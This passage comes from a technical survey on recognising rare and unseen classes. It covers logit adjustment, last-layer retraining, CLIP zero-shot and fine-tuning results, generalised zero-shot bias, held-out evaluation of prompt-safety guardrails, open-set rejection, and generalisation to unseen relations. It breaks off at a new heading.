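Suppose a common class has a prior of 0.99, a rare class has a prior of 0.01, and a picture gets logits of 3 for the common class and 0 for the rare one. The softmax probabilities are 95.3% and 4.7%, so the unadjusted classifier picks the common class. Adjustment adds $-\ln 0.99 \approx 0.01$ to the common logit and $-\ln 0.01 \approx 4.6$ to the rare one. The scores become 3.01 and 4.6, so the classifier now picks the rare class. If the two classes were equally frequent, the same picture would have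 an 83% chance of belonging to the rare class.

This adjustment lowers accuracy on the common class. If 100 of 10,000 inputs in the original mix get exactly these logits, and the network's probabilities are accurate, about 95 of the 100 belong to the common class and 5 to the rare one. The adjusted classifier gets the 5 right and the 95 wrong. The rare class has only 100 members among the 10,000 inputs, so its accuracy rises by 5 percentage points, while accuracy on the common class falls by about 1 point. Class-balanced accuracy rises by 2 points, but overall accuracy falls by 0.9 points.

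Optimising for class-balanced accuracy raises the overall error by an amount that depends on how much the classes overlap. Menon and colleagues tested the method on two overlapping clouds of points, one of which supplied 5% of the data. If each cloud has a variance of 1 in every direction, the rule with the best overall accuracy misclassifies 35% of the rare class and 0.7% of the common one, for an overall error of 2.4%. The rule with the best class-balanced accuracy misclassifies 7.9% of each class, so its overall error is also 7.9%, more than three times as high.

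Whether this is worthwhile depends on the inputs in use and on the cost of each kind of mistake. If the class frequencies in use are known, adding their logarithms to the adjusted logits gives the right correction for that mix. (When they are unknown, a developer can instead train for the worst possible mix.)

The same correction can be part of training. Ren, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Balanced Meta-Softmax for Long-Tailed Visual Recognition*, call their version Balanced Softmax. During training, it replaces the ordinary probability of the correct class with

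$$\hat p_y(x) = \frac{n_y\, e^{f_y(x)}}{\sum_j n_j\, e^{f_j(x)}},$$

and the loss is $-\log \hat p_y(x)$. Since $n_y$ is proportional to $\pi_y$, this is the same as adding $\log \pi_y$ to each logit, and Menon and colleagues derived the same loss. Common classes get a head start during training, so the network has to learn larger logits for rare classes to overcome it. In use, the head start disappears and the classifier simply picks the highest logit.

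*Adaptive Logit Adjustment Loss for Long-Tailed Visual Recognition* (2021) explains the effect through the size of the updates. At the same logit, a rare example now causes a larger update than a common one. With 99 common pictures, one rare picture and equal logits, the rare picture causes an upward update of size 0.99 to the rare class's logit. Each common picture causes a downward update of size 0.01 to the same logit, so the 99 common pictures together exactly balance the rare one.

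Menon and colleagues prove that both versions minimise class-balanced error, given unlimited data and a network that can represent the true probabilities. The gains were moderate in their experiments, which used limited data. On ImageNet-LT, class-balanced error fell from 53.1% to 49.7% with adjustment after training and to 48.9% with adjustment in the loss. On iNaturalist 2018, a naturally long-tailed set of 437,500 photographs of 8,142 species, it fell from 38.7% to 34.0% and 33.6%, respectively.

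Real networks are often overconfident or underconfident, so a value of $\tau$ other than 1 sometimes works better after training. On a long-tailed version of CIFAR-10, the best value lowered the error from 22.6% to 19.1%, but on ImageNet-LT it made almost no difference. Using both versions at once would correct for the prior twice. *Full Collapse Is Suboptimal* (2026) still applies logit adjustment after training with a much newer method.

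### Retraining only the last layer

Kang and colleagues asked whether imbalance damages the features or only the way the last layer uses them. They trained the whole network with ordinary sampling, froze the backbone and trained a new last layer with class-balanced sampling. If $z(x)$ stands for the frozen features and $w_j$ for the last layer's weights for class $j$, the logits are $f_j(x) = w_j^\top z(x)$ (leaving out a constant for each class) and the second stage solves

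$$\min_{w_1,\dots,w_C}\; \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C} \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_c}\big[-\log p_c(x)\big],$$

where $D_c$ is the set of training pictures of class $c$.

Retraining only the last layer raised few-shot accuracy on ImageNet-LT from 7.7% to 27.0% and lowered many-shot accuracy from 65.9% to 61.5%. The features therefore already contained much information about rare classes that the original last layer did not use. Retraining the backbone as well gave worse results in all three groups. Ordinary sampling produced the best features overall, even though it was the worst choice for training the backbone and last layer together.

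The original last layer also had longer weight vectors for common classes, which tends to enlarge their logits. Kang and colleagues found that shrinking the longer vectors, without any retraining, worked about as well as a new last layer. On Places-LT, which has between 5 and 4,980 pictures for each of 365 kinds of scene, shrinking them raised few-shot accuracy from 8.2% to 31.8% and lowered many-shot accuracy from 45.7% to 37.8%. But whether common classes have longer vectors depends on the training algorithm. When Menon and colleagues trained with Adam, another widely used algorithm, common classes no longer had longer vectors, and the correction stopped working.

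In July 2026, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline for Long-Tailed Recognition*, combined the two remedies. They first trained the whole network with Balanced Softmax. They then froze the backbone and continued training the last layer with the same loss, on batches of 8 pictures from each of up to 16 randomly chosen classes. Because both stages use the same features, any difference between them must come from the last layer. The averages over three training runs were:

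| | ImageNet-LT: many | Medium | Few | All | Places-LT: many | Medium | Few | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 68.8% | 47.0% | 22.4% | 46.0% | 39.2% | 18.5% | 6.6% | 21.4% |
| Ordinary, then last layer retrained | 65.2% | 50.5% | 32.5% | 49.4% | 39.0% | 25.3% | 13.7% | 25.9% |
| Balanced Softmax | 63.6% | 51.4% | 38.2% | 51.0% | 36.8% | 27.5% | 18.6% | 27.6% |
| Balanced Softmax, then last layer retrained | 54.5% | 48.5% | 45.1% | 49.4% | 26.2% | 30.5% | 28.4% | 28.4% |

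Retraining after Balanced Softmax raised few-shot accuracy by 6.9 points on ImageNet-LT and 9.8 points on Places-LT. It also helped few-shot classes in every run on six long-tailed versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. These few-shot figures are not comparable with Kang and colleagues', because the few-shot group here probably holds about a third of the classes, whereas the usual thresholds make only 136 of ImageNet-LT's 1,000 classes few-shot. The estimate of a third comes from the overall scores, which are almost exactly the plain averages of the scores for the three class groups.

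Terven and colleagues argue that researchers who propose more elaborate methods should compare them with a network whose last layer has had the same retraining. Otherwise, they may credit a new component with a gain that retraining alone would have produced. For example, their own elaborate method added artificial examples near the boundaries between classes. Its few-shot accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 20.7%, slightly above the 19.9% from Balanced Softmax, but retraining the last layer without the artificial examples gave 25.1%.

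This is a good reason to run the comparison, but it doesn't show that the last layer explains most published gains, because the study did not rerun other groups' methods with the control. Some of those methods also have much higher overall accuracy. Terven and colleagues list a best result of 60.4% on ImageNet-LT, compared with 49.4% for their own method, although the networks and training schedules differ.

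Their recipe may also overcorrect. Ren and colleagues warned in 2020 against combining balanced sampling with Balanced Softmax, because each compensates for class frequency. In theory, if an image fits a common and a rare class equally well and the common class has 99 times as many examples, the combination gives the rare class a logit 4.6 higher, when the two should be equal. The results fit this explanation. On Places-LT, the retrained network is more accurate on few-shot classes than on many-shot ones, and across all eight benchmark settings overall accuracy rose by only 0.85 points on average. Much of the few-shot gain is therefore offset by lower accuracy on common classes. Logit adjustment with a larger $\tau$ can shift accuracy in the same way without retraining, so a fairer test would compare the two methods at equal many-shot accuracy.

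### What large pretrained models changed

When a class has only five pictures, pretraining on other data can supply information that those pictures lack, which correcting for the class prior cannot do. CLIP, an image-text model that OpenAI trained on pictures and captions from the web, can label a picture by comparing it with written class names. Its results are called zero-shot because it needs no labelled examples from the benchmark it is tested on.

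Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Long-Tailed Adaptation of Vision-Language Models*, report how CLIP performs on three long-tailed benchmarks, before and after adapting it with unlabelled pictures. Their paper, from October 2026, introduces a method called MARS and compares it with seven others, of which UEO had the best average:

| | Places-LT | ImageNet-LT | iNaturalist 2018 (subset) | Average |
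|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 38.33% | 59.71% | 69.33% | 55.79% |
| UEO | 39.71% | 60.23% | 70.17% | 56.70% |
| MARS | 41.35% | 62.96% | 73.33% | 59.21% |

CLIP scored higher than the best 2019 systems of Kang and colleagues, which had reached 37.9% on Places-LT and 53.3% on ImageNet-LT, even though it used no labelled pictures from either benchmark. This is partly because many of the rare classes in these benchmarks are not rare elsewhere. Both benchmarks were made by removing pictures from balanced collections, and CLIP may have been trained on thousands of web pictures of an object that has only five in ImageNet-LT.

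The iNaturalist figure is harder to interpret because it covers only a subset of the benchmark. On the full set, *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2023) found that zero-shot CLIP identified broad groups such as kingdoms and phyla well but species poorly. *SciLT* (2026) reports that fine-tuning pretrained models (training them further on the benchmark's labelled pictures) brings large gains on ImageNet-LT and Places-LT but only marginal ones on iNaturalist, which it attributes to iNaturalist's thousands of finely divided classes. Pretraining therefore seems to help least with classes that are also rare on the web or are hard to tell from related classes.

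Adaptation without labels also fails differently from ordinary training, because the model learns from labels that it gave the pictures itself. Many methods assume that every class should get about the same number of labels, so when the pictures are long-tailed, they assign pictures of common classes to rare ones. On a set of remote-sensing images, one such method increased the number of these errors from 428 to 1,060. This harms the common classes most. MARS avoids much of this by checking changes in the model's answers against the groups that the original CLIP found in the pictures. Three of the seven other methods had a lower average on the three large benchmarks than CLIP with no adaptation.

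### When fine-tuning hurts rare classes

Labelled pictures can raise accuracy much further, but training only part of the model sometimes works better than updating all of it. Shi and colleagues compared full fine-tuning of CLIP with training only a new last layer, using a logit-adjusted loss for both. Training only the last layer gave higher accuracy, with 73.5% against 72.9% on ImageNet-LT and 48.5% against 46.4% on Places-LT. Full fine-tuning improved accuracy on common classes but lowered it by a larger amount on rare ones.

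The adjusted loss could not prevent this, because logit adjustment assumes that the training and test pictures of a class have the same distribution of features. Full fine-tuning broke that assumption for rare classes by fitting the features closely to their few training pictures. The model then treated new pictures of those classes as less typical than they were, and no correction based on class counts can fix that.

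Updating only a small part of the model largely avoided the problem. When Shi and colleagues trained an arbitrary 0.1% to 2% of the weights, the model matched full fine-tuning on common classes and beat it on rare ones. *LIFT+* (Shi, Wei and Li, 2025) again found that lighter fine-tuning worked better. But training few weights is not enough by itself. Prompt tuning freezes the model and learns only a small set of extra inputs, yet *Cluster-Aware Neural Collapse Prompt Tuning for Long-Tailed Generalization of Vision-Language Models* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that it still tends to overfit common classes.

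Fine-tuning can leave a model worse at recognising rare classes than it was before. Ben Baruch, Biham and colleagues tested this in *Cross-Prompt Inference Mitigates Rare-Class Suppression in Imbalanced VLM Finetuning* (October 2026), using models that read a picture and a written prompt and answer with a class name. From each of six datasets they took 10 classes with many training pictures and 10 with few, often pairing a common class with a rare lookalike. On the datasets with finely divided classes, accuracy on common classes approached 100% within one pass through the data, while accuracy on rare classes fell below its level before fine-tuning and stayed there.

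Accuracy on rare classes fell further when the imbalance was greater and when the rare classes looked more like the common ones. For birds and aircraft, it had collapsed by the time common classes had about 30 times as many pictures as rare ones. Rare classes of food dishes kept most of their accuracy even at a ratio of more than 100 to 1.

To find out whether the model had lost its knowledge of the rare classes, Ben Baruch and colleagues split the computation in each layer into the part that the original model would have performed and the part that fine-tuning added. If $h_\ell$ is the input to layer $\ell$, its output is

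$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + \text{original part} + \lambda \times \text{fine-tuned part}.$$

Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives the fine-tuned model, and setting $\lambda = 0$ removes what fine-tuning added. Lowering $\lambda$ from 1 to 0 raised accuracy on rare classes from 34.3% to 77.7% for aircraft and from 67.9% to 89.2% for food, so much of the knowledge about these classes evidently remained after fine-tuning. This remedy is crude because it also removes what these layers learned about the common classes.

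A less drastic remedy is to change the prompt. The prompts in these experiments described the classes, and models usually did better on rare classes when the description differed from the one used in fine-tuning. The change raised accuracy on rare aircraft from 35.5% to 41.0% on average, and on rare birds from 40.8% to 46.3%. Rewording a prompt that contained only class names did not help. Oversampling, which repeats the rare pictures during fine-tuning, raised accuracy on rare birds to 57.4% with the prompt unchanged, and adding a new description usually raised it further. Without oversampling, the new descriptions lowered accuracy on common classes by 0.2 points for food and 6.6 points for birds.

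## Recognising types never seen in training

Resampling and logit adjustment need at least one training picture of every class. An ordinary classifier has no output for a class that is missing from its training data, such as the duiker in the Serengeti photographs. To name such a class, a system needs *side information*, a description that links the new class to what it has already learned. The description may be a list of visible features, a written definition or the class name alone. Researchers have called this problem zero-shot learning since 2009.

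### A zebra as a striped horse

Early image systems relied on *attributes*, features such as stripes or hooves that many classes share. Suppose the training pictures show horses, tigers and cows but no zebras. The system learns a separate detector for each attribute, using the tigers for stripes and the horses and cows for hooves. Someone also lists each class's attributes, including the zebra's.

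Given a new picture $x$, each detector estimates the probability that its attribute is present. A simple score for class $c$ multiplies the probabilities that each attribute matches the description of $c$:

$$\text{score}(c) = \prod_m P(a_m = a_m^c \mid x),$$

where $a_m^c$ is 1 if class $c$ has attribute $m$ and 0 if it doesn't. If the detectors give a picture 0.9 for stripes, 0.8 for hooves and 0.7 for a mane, the scores are:

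| Class | Stripes | Hooves | Mane | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra (no training pictures) | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504 |
| Horse | No | Yes | Yes | 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.056 |
| Tiger | Yes | No | No | 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.054 |
| Cow | No | Yes | No | 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.024 |

The system picks the zebra, which it has never seen. It can still go wrong if an attribute looks different on the new class. For example, a detector that learned about stripes only from tigers may respond to orange fur instead of stripes. Each class also needs a different description. Plains zebras and Grévy's zebras have the same three entries in this table, so they would always tie. More attributes would separate them, but someone has to choose them and fill in the table for every class.

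### How CLIP compares pictures with names

CLIP avoids the hand-written table by learning from captions. It has two networks, an image encoder $f_{\text{img}}$ and a text encoder $f_{\text{text}}$, which turn pictures and text into vectors of the same length. Training adjusts both networks so that each picture's vector lies close to the vector of its own caption and far from those of other captions.

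To classify a picture, CLIP first turns each candidate name $y_k$ into a vector, usually from a phrase such as "a photo of a zebra". It then scales all the vectors to length 1,

$$v_x = \frac{f_{\text{img}}(x)}{\lVert f_{\text{img}}(x)\rVert}, \qquad t_k = \frac{f_{\text{text}}(y_k)}{\lVert f_{\text{text}}(y_k)\rVert},$$

and picks the name with the largest product $v_x^\top t_k$, the cosine similarity. A softmax turns the similarities into probabilities:

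$$p(y_k \mid x) = \frac{e^{v_x^\top t_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{v_x^\top t_j/\tau}}.$$

The constant $\tau$, called the temperature, controls how strongly small differences in similarity affect the probabilities (it is unrelated to the $\tau$ of logit adjustment). With $\tau = 0.01$ and similarities of 0.30 for "zebra", 0.27 for "horse" and 0.22 for "tiger", "zebra" has a probability of about 95%. Adding a class to the list requires only its name.

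Unlike a table of attributes, the vectors don't show which features led to the answer. Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*, bring the attributes back. They multiply both vectors by a matrix $A$ with one column for each of several thousand concepts, such as "has feathers". The score for a class is then a sum over concepts,

$$\sum_j (v_x A)_j\,(t_k A)_j,$$

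and each term shows how much one concept contributed. The language model GPT-3 had generated the concepts from the class names, so nobody had to write them by hand.

### When seen and unseen classes compete

The easiest zero-shot test allows only unseen classes as answers. In use, inputs rarely come marked as new, so the *generalised* zero-shot test allows both seen and unseen classes. In this test, systems tend to mistake unseen classes for seen ones. *Hyperbolic Multimodal Generative Representation Learning for Generalized Zero-Shot Multimodal Information Extraction* (2026) attributes this bias to training only on examples from seen classes.

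If accuracy is $s$ on seen classes and $u$ on unseen ones, the usual summary is their harmonic mean,

$$H = \frac{2su}{s+u}.$$

A system that scores 80% on seen classes and 10% on unseen ones has an ordinary average of 45% but a harmonic mean of 17.8%. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two scores, so a system can't make up for failure on unseen classes by doing well on seen ones.

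Ozdemir and colleagues split the classes of five datasets into 80% seen and 20% unseen, and used only the seen classes to train the matrix $A$. Three of the datasets gave these results:

| | CLIP: seen | Unseen | $H$ | With concepts: seen | Unseen | $H$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 37.0% | 45.4% | 40.8% | 36.5% | 44.9% | 40.3% |
| CUB (bird species) | 46.8% | 48.1% | 47.4% | 45.7% | 47.3% | 46.5% |
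| ImageNet | 51.3% | 54.8% | 53.0% | 46.8% | 49.4% | 48.1% |

All of these scores are similar for seen and unseen classes, but CLIP's own balance doesn't show that it generalises to unseen classes. The split applies only to the added concept layer, and CLIP's pretraining may have included pictures from both groups. The relevant evidence is the change caused by the added layer, which lowered ImageNet accuracy by 4.5 points for seen classes and 5.4 for unseen ones. Training on the seen classes therefore created hardly any bias toward them.

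The same experiments show that a lower score in the generalised test doesn't prove bias either. On a 100-class part of ImageNet, unmodified CLIP scored 85.5% on the 20 unseen classes when they were the only candidates and 70.7% when all 100 classes were candidates. Nothing had biased CLIP towards the other 80, so the drop probably comes from the larger number of possible mistakes.

Where the bias is real, the simplest correction subtracts a constant $\gamma$ from the score of every seen class. *Adversarial Robustness in Zero-Shot Learning* (2025) gives the rule as

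$$\tilde y = \arg\max_{y}\big[\text{similarity}(x,y) - \gamma\,\mathbb{I}(y \text{ is seen})\big],$$

where $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 for a seen class and 0 for an unseen one. If "horse" scores 0.62 and "zebra" scores 0.55, a $\gamma$ of 0.1 changes the answer to "zebra". A very large $\gamma$ rules out seen classes altogether, and a very negative one rules out unseen classes. This resembles logit adjustment, but class frequencies can't supply the constant here. An unseen class has a frequency of zero, so $-\log \pi_y$ would be infinite and the unseen class would always win. A developer can instead hold back a few training classes and choose the $\gamma$ that works best on them.

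Other remedies change the training or split the decision into two steps. *Few-Shot Inspired Generative Zero-Shot Learning* (2025) describes methods that generate artificial features for unseen classes from their descriptions, then train an ordinary classifier on all classes. For handwritten words, *A statistical approach to bias in zero-shot learning* (2026) proposes first deciding whether a word was in the training vocabulary, then searching only the seen or only the unseen words. But *Prototype-Guided Curriculum Learning for Zero-Shot Learning* (2025) notes that many existing methods still score much higher on seen classes than on unseen ones.

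### Whether "unseen" still means unseen

A zero-shot test of a model like CLIP does not exclude the test classes from pretraining, so the pretraining data may contain many captioned pictures of them.

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, counted how often this happens. They collected 4,029 concepts from 27 test datasets and searched five pretraining datasets for them. A picture counted toward a concept only if the caption contained the word and an image-tagging model also found the concept in the picture. They then compared the counts with the performance of 34 models, of which 10 were versions of CLIP and 24 generated images from text. Performance followed the pattern

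$$\text{performance} \approx a + b \log_{10}(\text{number of pictures}).$$

Each tenfold increase in pictures therefore gives roughly the same gain. If going from 100 pictures to 1,000 adds 10 points, going from 100,000 to a million adds another 10 but takes 900,000 extra pictures.

Concepts that are rare on the web may also be harder to recognise, which could produce a similar pattern even if frequency had no effect. Udandarao and colleagues found the same trend when they repeated the analysis on models trained with 30 million artificial picture-caption pairs, in which the concepts had a different distribution. This is good evidence that frequency itself matters. The trend also held when they removed the 50 million training examples most similar to the test pictures.

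The "Let It Wag!" test covers 290 of the rarest concepts, including eggnog and the wormsnake. Forty CLIP models scored up to 20 points lower on it than on ImageNet, even though ImageNet has more than three times as many classes to confuse. Larger models were closing the gap, with each extra point on ImageNet going with about 1.6 extra points on the rare concepts.

Later work has extended the finding. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) reports that accuracy also depends on how often pairs of concepts occur together. In October 2026, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains OOD?*, tested 37 vision-language models on 560 unusual concepts. They counted a concept as recognised if the similarity between picture and name exceeded a threshold, which they set separately for each model so that about 95% of ordinary pictures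 stayed below it for every name on the list. The average recognition rates did not rise steadily with release year:

| Release year | Models | All pictures | Harder subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 5 | 61.6% | 22.8% |
| 2022 | 9 | 73.6% | 48.4% |
| 2023 | 16 | 62.9% | 41.1% |
| 2024 | 3 | 74.6% | 51.4% |
| 2025 | 4 | 72.5% | 52.4% |

These averages depend heavily on which models are in each year's group. The 2023 group includes two models from the small and medium settings of the DataComp project, which recognised only 1.3% and 25.1% of all pictures. Without them, the 2023 averages would be 70.0% and 46.2%. The 2025 group consists of four versions of one model, SigLIP2. The 2021 group contains only OpenAI's CLIP models. The harder subset is made up of pictures that one of these CLIP models matched poorly with their names, so the group's low score of 22.8% is partly a result of how the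 pictures were selected.

The amount of training data seems to explain more than the release year does. Two versions of MetaCLIP have the same architecture and release year, but one was trained on 400 million picture-caption pairs and the other on a much larger set. The one trained on more data recognised 79.0% of all pictures and 58.3% of the harder subset, compared with 62.6% and 36.2% for the other. This fits the pattern from 2024. However, all 37 models are CLIP-style encoders, so the results don't show how well the large general-purpose models of 2026 handle rare concepts.

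Frequency can also bias a model toward the wrong answer. Agarwal and colleagues correlated emotion recognition with word frequency, but found stronger evidence in the models' mistakes. The models often labelled disappointment as sadness but almost never sadness as disappointment, whereas a mere resemblance between the two emotions should produce both mistakes. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL on equal numbers of videos for each emotion spread its answers more evenly and improved recognition of rare emotions, so the model could tell at least some of them apart. Neither result shows that word frequency in pretraining caused the bias, because two specialised video classifiers without text pretraining were also much worse on rare emotions after unbalanced fine-tuning.

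### What text alone can supply

Udandarao and colleagues counted matched pictures and captions, but a model may also learn about a category from text without pictures. In *Cross-Modal Taxonomic Generalization in (Vision-) Language Models*, Xu, Sandoval-Castañeda and colleagues (2026) tested this by controlling what a model was shown. They joined an image encoder trained without text to a language model trained without pictures. They kept both frozen and trained only a small network between them, using questions such as "Is there a koala in this image?"

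The data covered 1,216 specific categories, such as koala and crow, and 53 higher-level ones, such as animal and bird. In the strictest experiment, the training questions included none of the higher-level categories. The combined model could still detect birds in new pictures with better-than-chance accuracy. When a randomly initialised language model replaced the trained one, performance was close to chance, so the knowledge must have come from text.

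The model generalised to a higher-level category such as "bird" only when the category was visually coherent, meaning that its members look alike, so it was not simply applying a rule that every crow is a bird. When Xu and colleagues shuffled the labels so that "crow" went with pictures of kayaks and "cardinal" with pictures of hummus, the model learned the false labels but no longer generalised to "bird". When they shuffled labels only among birds, it generalised almost as well as before. Among the 53 categories, the more coherent ones also had higher scores, but how well the language model had learned the category from text made no detectable difference.

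This result qualifies the finding about frequency but doesn't contradict it. A model can recognise a category without any labelled pictures of it, but words like "bird" are extremely common in text, and the model had labelled pictures of many kinds of bird. The experiment doesn't show that a model could recognise a category that is rare in both text and pictures. Xu and colleagues also tried to test spatial relations such as "above", but their models failed to learn the task.

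### Safety classifiers and new kinds of harm

Developers of language models use classifiers called guardrails to screen prompts for harmful requests. New kinds of harm keep appearing, so a guardrail has to handle types that its training data lacked. Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, chose four risk topics at random, removed every training example of them and compared the result with full training. The scores are F1 for detecting unsafe prompts:

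| Topic | All topics in training | Topic removed |
|---|---|---|
| Violence and physical harm | 98.7 | 100.0 |
| False or misleading information | 98.9 | 98.9 |
| Fraud and illegal activities | 89.9 | 88.9 |
| Copyright violations | 87.3 | 62.2 |

In three of the four cases, the classifier did about as well when the topic was left out of training. The task is easier than naming a zebra, because the classifier only has to assign the new type to a familiar category, "unsafe". Violence and fraud probably share wording and intent with topics that remained in training. A request for the full text of a novel shares much less, which may explain the drop for copyright. If the copyright test prompts were all unsafe, every flag would be correct. Because F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, a score of 62.2 would then mean that the classifier caught only about 45% of the prompts, down from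 77%.

Naming the kind of harm is harder than detecting that a conversation is unsafe. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) introduced GuardZoo, a benchmark of 32,460 conversations with 15 unsafe categories. Without further training, the guardrail Qwen3Guard-8B had an F1 of 80.2 for detecting unsafe conversations but only 26.6 for naming the category, averaged over categories. Fine-tuning on GuardZoo raised these to 91.3 and 70.5. The low starting score for naming may be partly due to mismatched labels, since guardrails learn their developers' own categories and GuardZoo divides harms differently.

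The fine-tuned models did much worse on conversations from two sources that Mo and colleagues had kept out of training. Qwen3Guard-8B's F1 score fell to 36.9 for detecting unsafe conversations and 19.2 for naming the category. Its accuracy fell less, from 89.0% to 81.5%, so a different proportion of unsafe conversations may account for some of the drop in F1. The 15 categories were the same as in training, which suggests that a new source of prompts can reduce performance more than a new topic. A guardrail that passes a test on topics removed from training may still fail on prompts from a different group of users.

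Once developers have examples of a new harm, training a guardrail on them can make it worse at detecting the old categories. Mo and colleagues avoid much of this loss by training a small separate classifier for each new group of harms and leaving the existing ones unchanged. A routing model, which they update with a sample of old and new data, selects the classifiers that examine each conversation.

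### Inputs that fit no listed class

Every method so far assumes that the right answer is on the list of candidates. *Open-set recognition* drops this assumption. *Uncertainty Estimation for the Open-Set Text Classification systems* (2026) describes the task for text as choosing one of the known classes or rejecting the input as unknown. A customer-service chatbot, for example, should recognise a request that falls outside its list of services. (Language models face a related choice when a question concerns a fact they don't know.)

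The usual approach is to reject an input if the highest class probability falls below a threshold. This can fail because a softmax only compares the candidates with one another. Suppose CLIP is given a photo of a duiker, but the list of labels doesn't include "duiker", and the similarities are 0.24 for "impala", 0.20 for "warthog" and 0.19 for "wildebeest". With $\tau = 0.01$, "impala" gets a probability of about 98%, higher than the 95% for the correctly labelled zebra earlier, even though the photo matches its label less well. A threshold on the similarity itself would work better here, since 0.24 is well below the zebra's 0.30.

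A model can also be confident when it mistakes one listed class for another. In *ViLU*, Lafon, Karmim and colleagues (2025) show a picture of an American Eskimo dog that a vision-language model confidently labels as a Siberian husky. They train a second network to predict such errors from the picture, the chosen name and the other candidate names. This detects errors better than using the model's highest probability. However, the second network has to learn from examples of right and wrong answers, which a developer won't have for a class that nobody expected.

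A common measure of rejection is the false positive rate at 95%, or FPR95. The developer sets the threshold so that the system accepts 95% of inputs from known classes, then measures what share of unknown inputs it accepts. Luo and colleagues treated breeds of cats and dogs as the known classes and their 560 unusual concepts as unknown. The FPR95 was 65%, so the system accepted about two thirds of the unknown pictures.

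If 50 of every 1,000 pictures were unknown, a system with this error rate would accept about 33 of them and reject about 17. It would also reject about 48 of the 950 known pictures, so nearly three quarters of its rejections would be mistakes. Raising the threshold would make it reject more unknown pictures, but also more known ones.

For models like CLIP, developers can also extend the list of names. Luo and colleagues mention methods that add names from outside the task, so that the model can reject a picture that best matches one of them. This works only if the extra names cover the unexpected input or something similar to it.

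A few labelled examples of unknown inputs may help as well. Luo and colleagues trained simple classifiers on CLIP's features to separate their unusual pictures from ordinary ones, a task where guessing gives 50% accuracy. Accuracy on the harder subset rose from 60.3% with one example of each kind to 86.7% with thirty. But more than a third of the pictures in that subset came from image generators, so the classifiers may have partly learned to recognise generated images.

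## Handling relations never seen in training

Suppose a system has learned the relation "is the employer of" from thousands of companies. Asking who works for a company founded last week tests whether the system can apply that relation to a new entity. Asking who audits the company, when no training example involved auditing, tests whether it can handle a new relation. A system can do well on the first test and fail almost completely on the second. The two are easy to confuse because the training data lacks the answer in both cases.

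### Unseen entities, unseen relations, or both

Research on knowledge graphs keeps the two apart by comparing the training graph with the test graph. If $E$ stands for the entities in a graph and $R$ for its relations, the settings are:

| Setting | Entities | Relations |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | $E_{test} \subseteq E_{train}$ | $R_{test} \subseteq R_{train}$ |
| Unseen entities | $E_{test}$ and $E_{train}$ share nothing | $R_{test} \subseteq R_{train}$ |
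| Unseen relations | $E_{test} \subseteq E_{train}$ | Some of $R_{test}$ lies outside $R_{train}$ |
| Both | $E_{test}$ and $E_{train}$ share nothing | Some of $R_{test}$ lies outside $R_{train}$ |

Only the last two rows test relation-level generalisation, since an unseen entity is usually just a new example of a known type.

Some test sets mix known and new relations. *QORH* (Xu, 2026) uses four test sets, FB-25, FB-50, FB-75 and FB-100, each named for the approximate percentage of its facts that involve unseen relations. FB-25 therefore mostly tests known relations on new entities. Only FB-100 shares no relations with its training graph.

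### Known relations with new names

Large language models handle new names well when the relation is familiar. In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, Qin, Cohen and Reddy (October 2026) tested 11 open models with 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters. Each prompt stated two facts, such as "Alice has daughter Beth" and "Beth has daughter Carol", and then asked about a relationship that followed from them. The 14 tasks covered family trees, orderings such as age, interactions such as those between genes, and equivalences. Models above roughly ten billion parameters answered reliably on most tasks and did about as well when random three-letter strings replaced the names.

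To find out why the names mattered so little, Qin and colleagues edited the models' internal states. They ran a second prompt, in which Daisy has a daughter Eve and Eve has a daughter Fiona. They then copied the internal vectors for "Eve" over those for "Beth" in the first prompt. If the vectors had stored "has mother Daisy", the model would have named Daisy as Eve's mother. Instead it answered as if Alice were Eve's mother and Carol her daughter, so Eve had taken over Beth's place in the first family. Further edits suggested that the vector for a name is roughly a sum,

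$$a(\text{name}, \text{role}) \approx \phi_{\text{name}}(\text{name}) + \phi_{\text{role}}(\text{role}).$$

A new name changes only the first term, so what the model has learned about the role still applies. But relations like "has daughter" are extremely common in text, so the experiment provides no evidence about new relations.

This ability can disappear during further training. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, report experiments from September 2026 in which language models learned a relation between symbols and then answered questions with four possible answers, so guessing would give 25%. Some questions used symbols from training and others used unseen ones. The models then continued training in one of three ways:

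| Stage | Familiar symbols | Unseen symbols |
|---|---|---|
| After learning the relation | 100.0% | 87.5% |
| Further training on all the text | 87.2% | 40.2% |
| Further training with a fixed extra weight on the relation's answers | 100.0% | 75.5% |
| Further training that alternates between all the text and the relation's answers | 100.0% | 83.3% |

A developer who tested only familiar symbols would miss the loss of accuracy on unseen ones. With the fixed weight, accuracy on unseen symbols fell by 12 points while accuracy on familiar symbols did not change. With ordinary further training, accuracy fell moderately on familiar symbols and much more on unseen ones.

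Yang and colleagues also found an internal signal that marks which part of the text contains the answer. Removing it from the original model reduced accuracy on unseen symbols from 87.5% to 25.0%, the level of guessing. Ordinary further training first weakened the signal and then restored its use for questions about familiar symbols, but its use did not recover as much for unseen ones. The models could still answer questions about familiar symbols when unfamiliar objects appeared elsewhere in the text, so the difficulty came from the symbol being asked about.

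The 87.5% is an average of two training runs in which the model had learned to handle unseen symbols, so it is not a typical success rate.

### Reading a description of the relation

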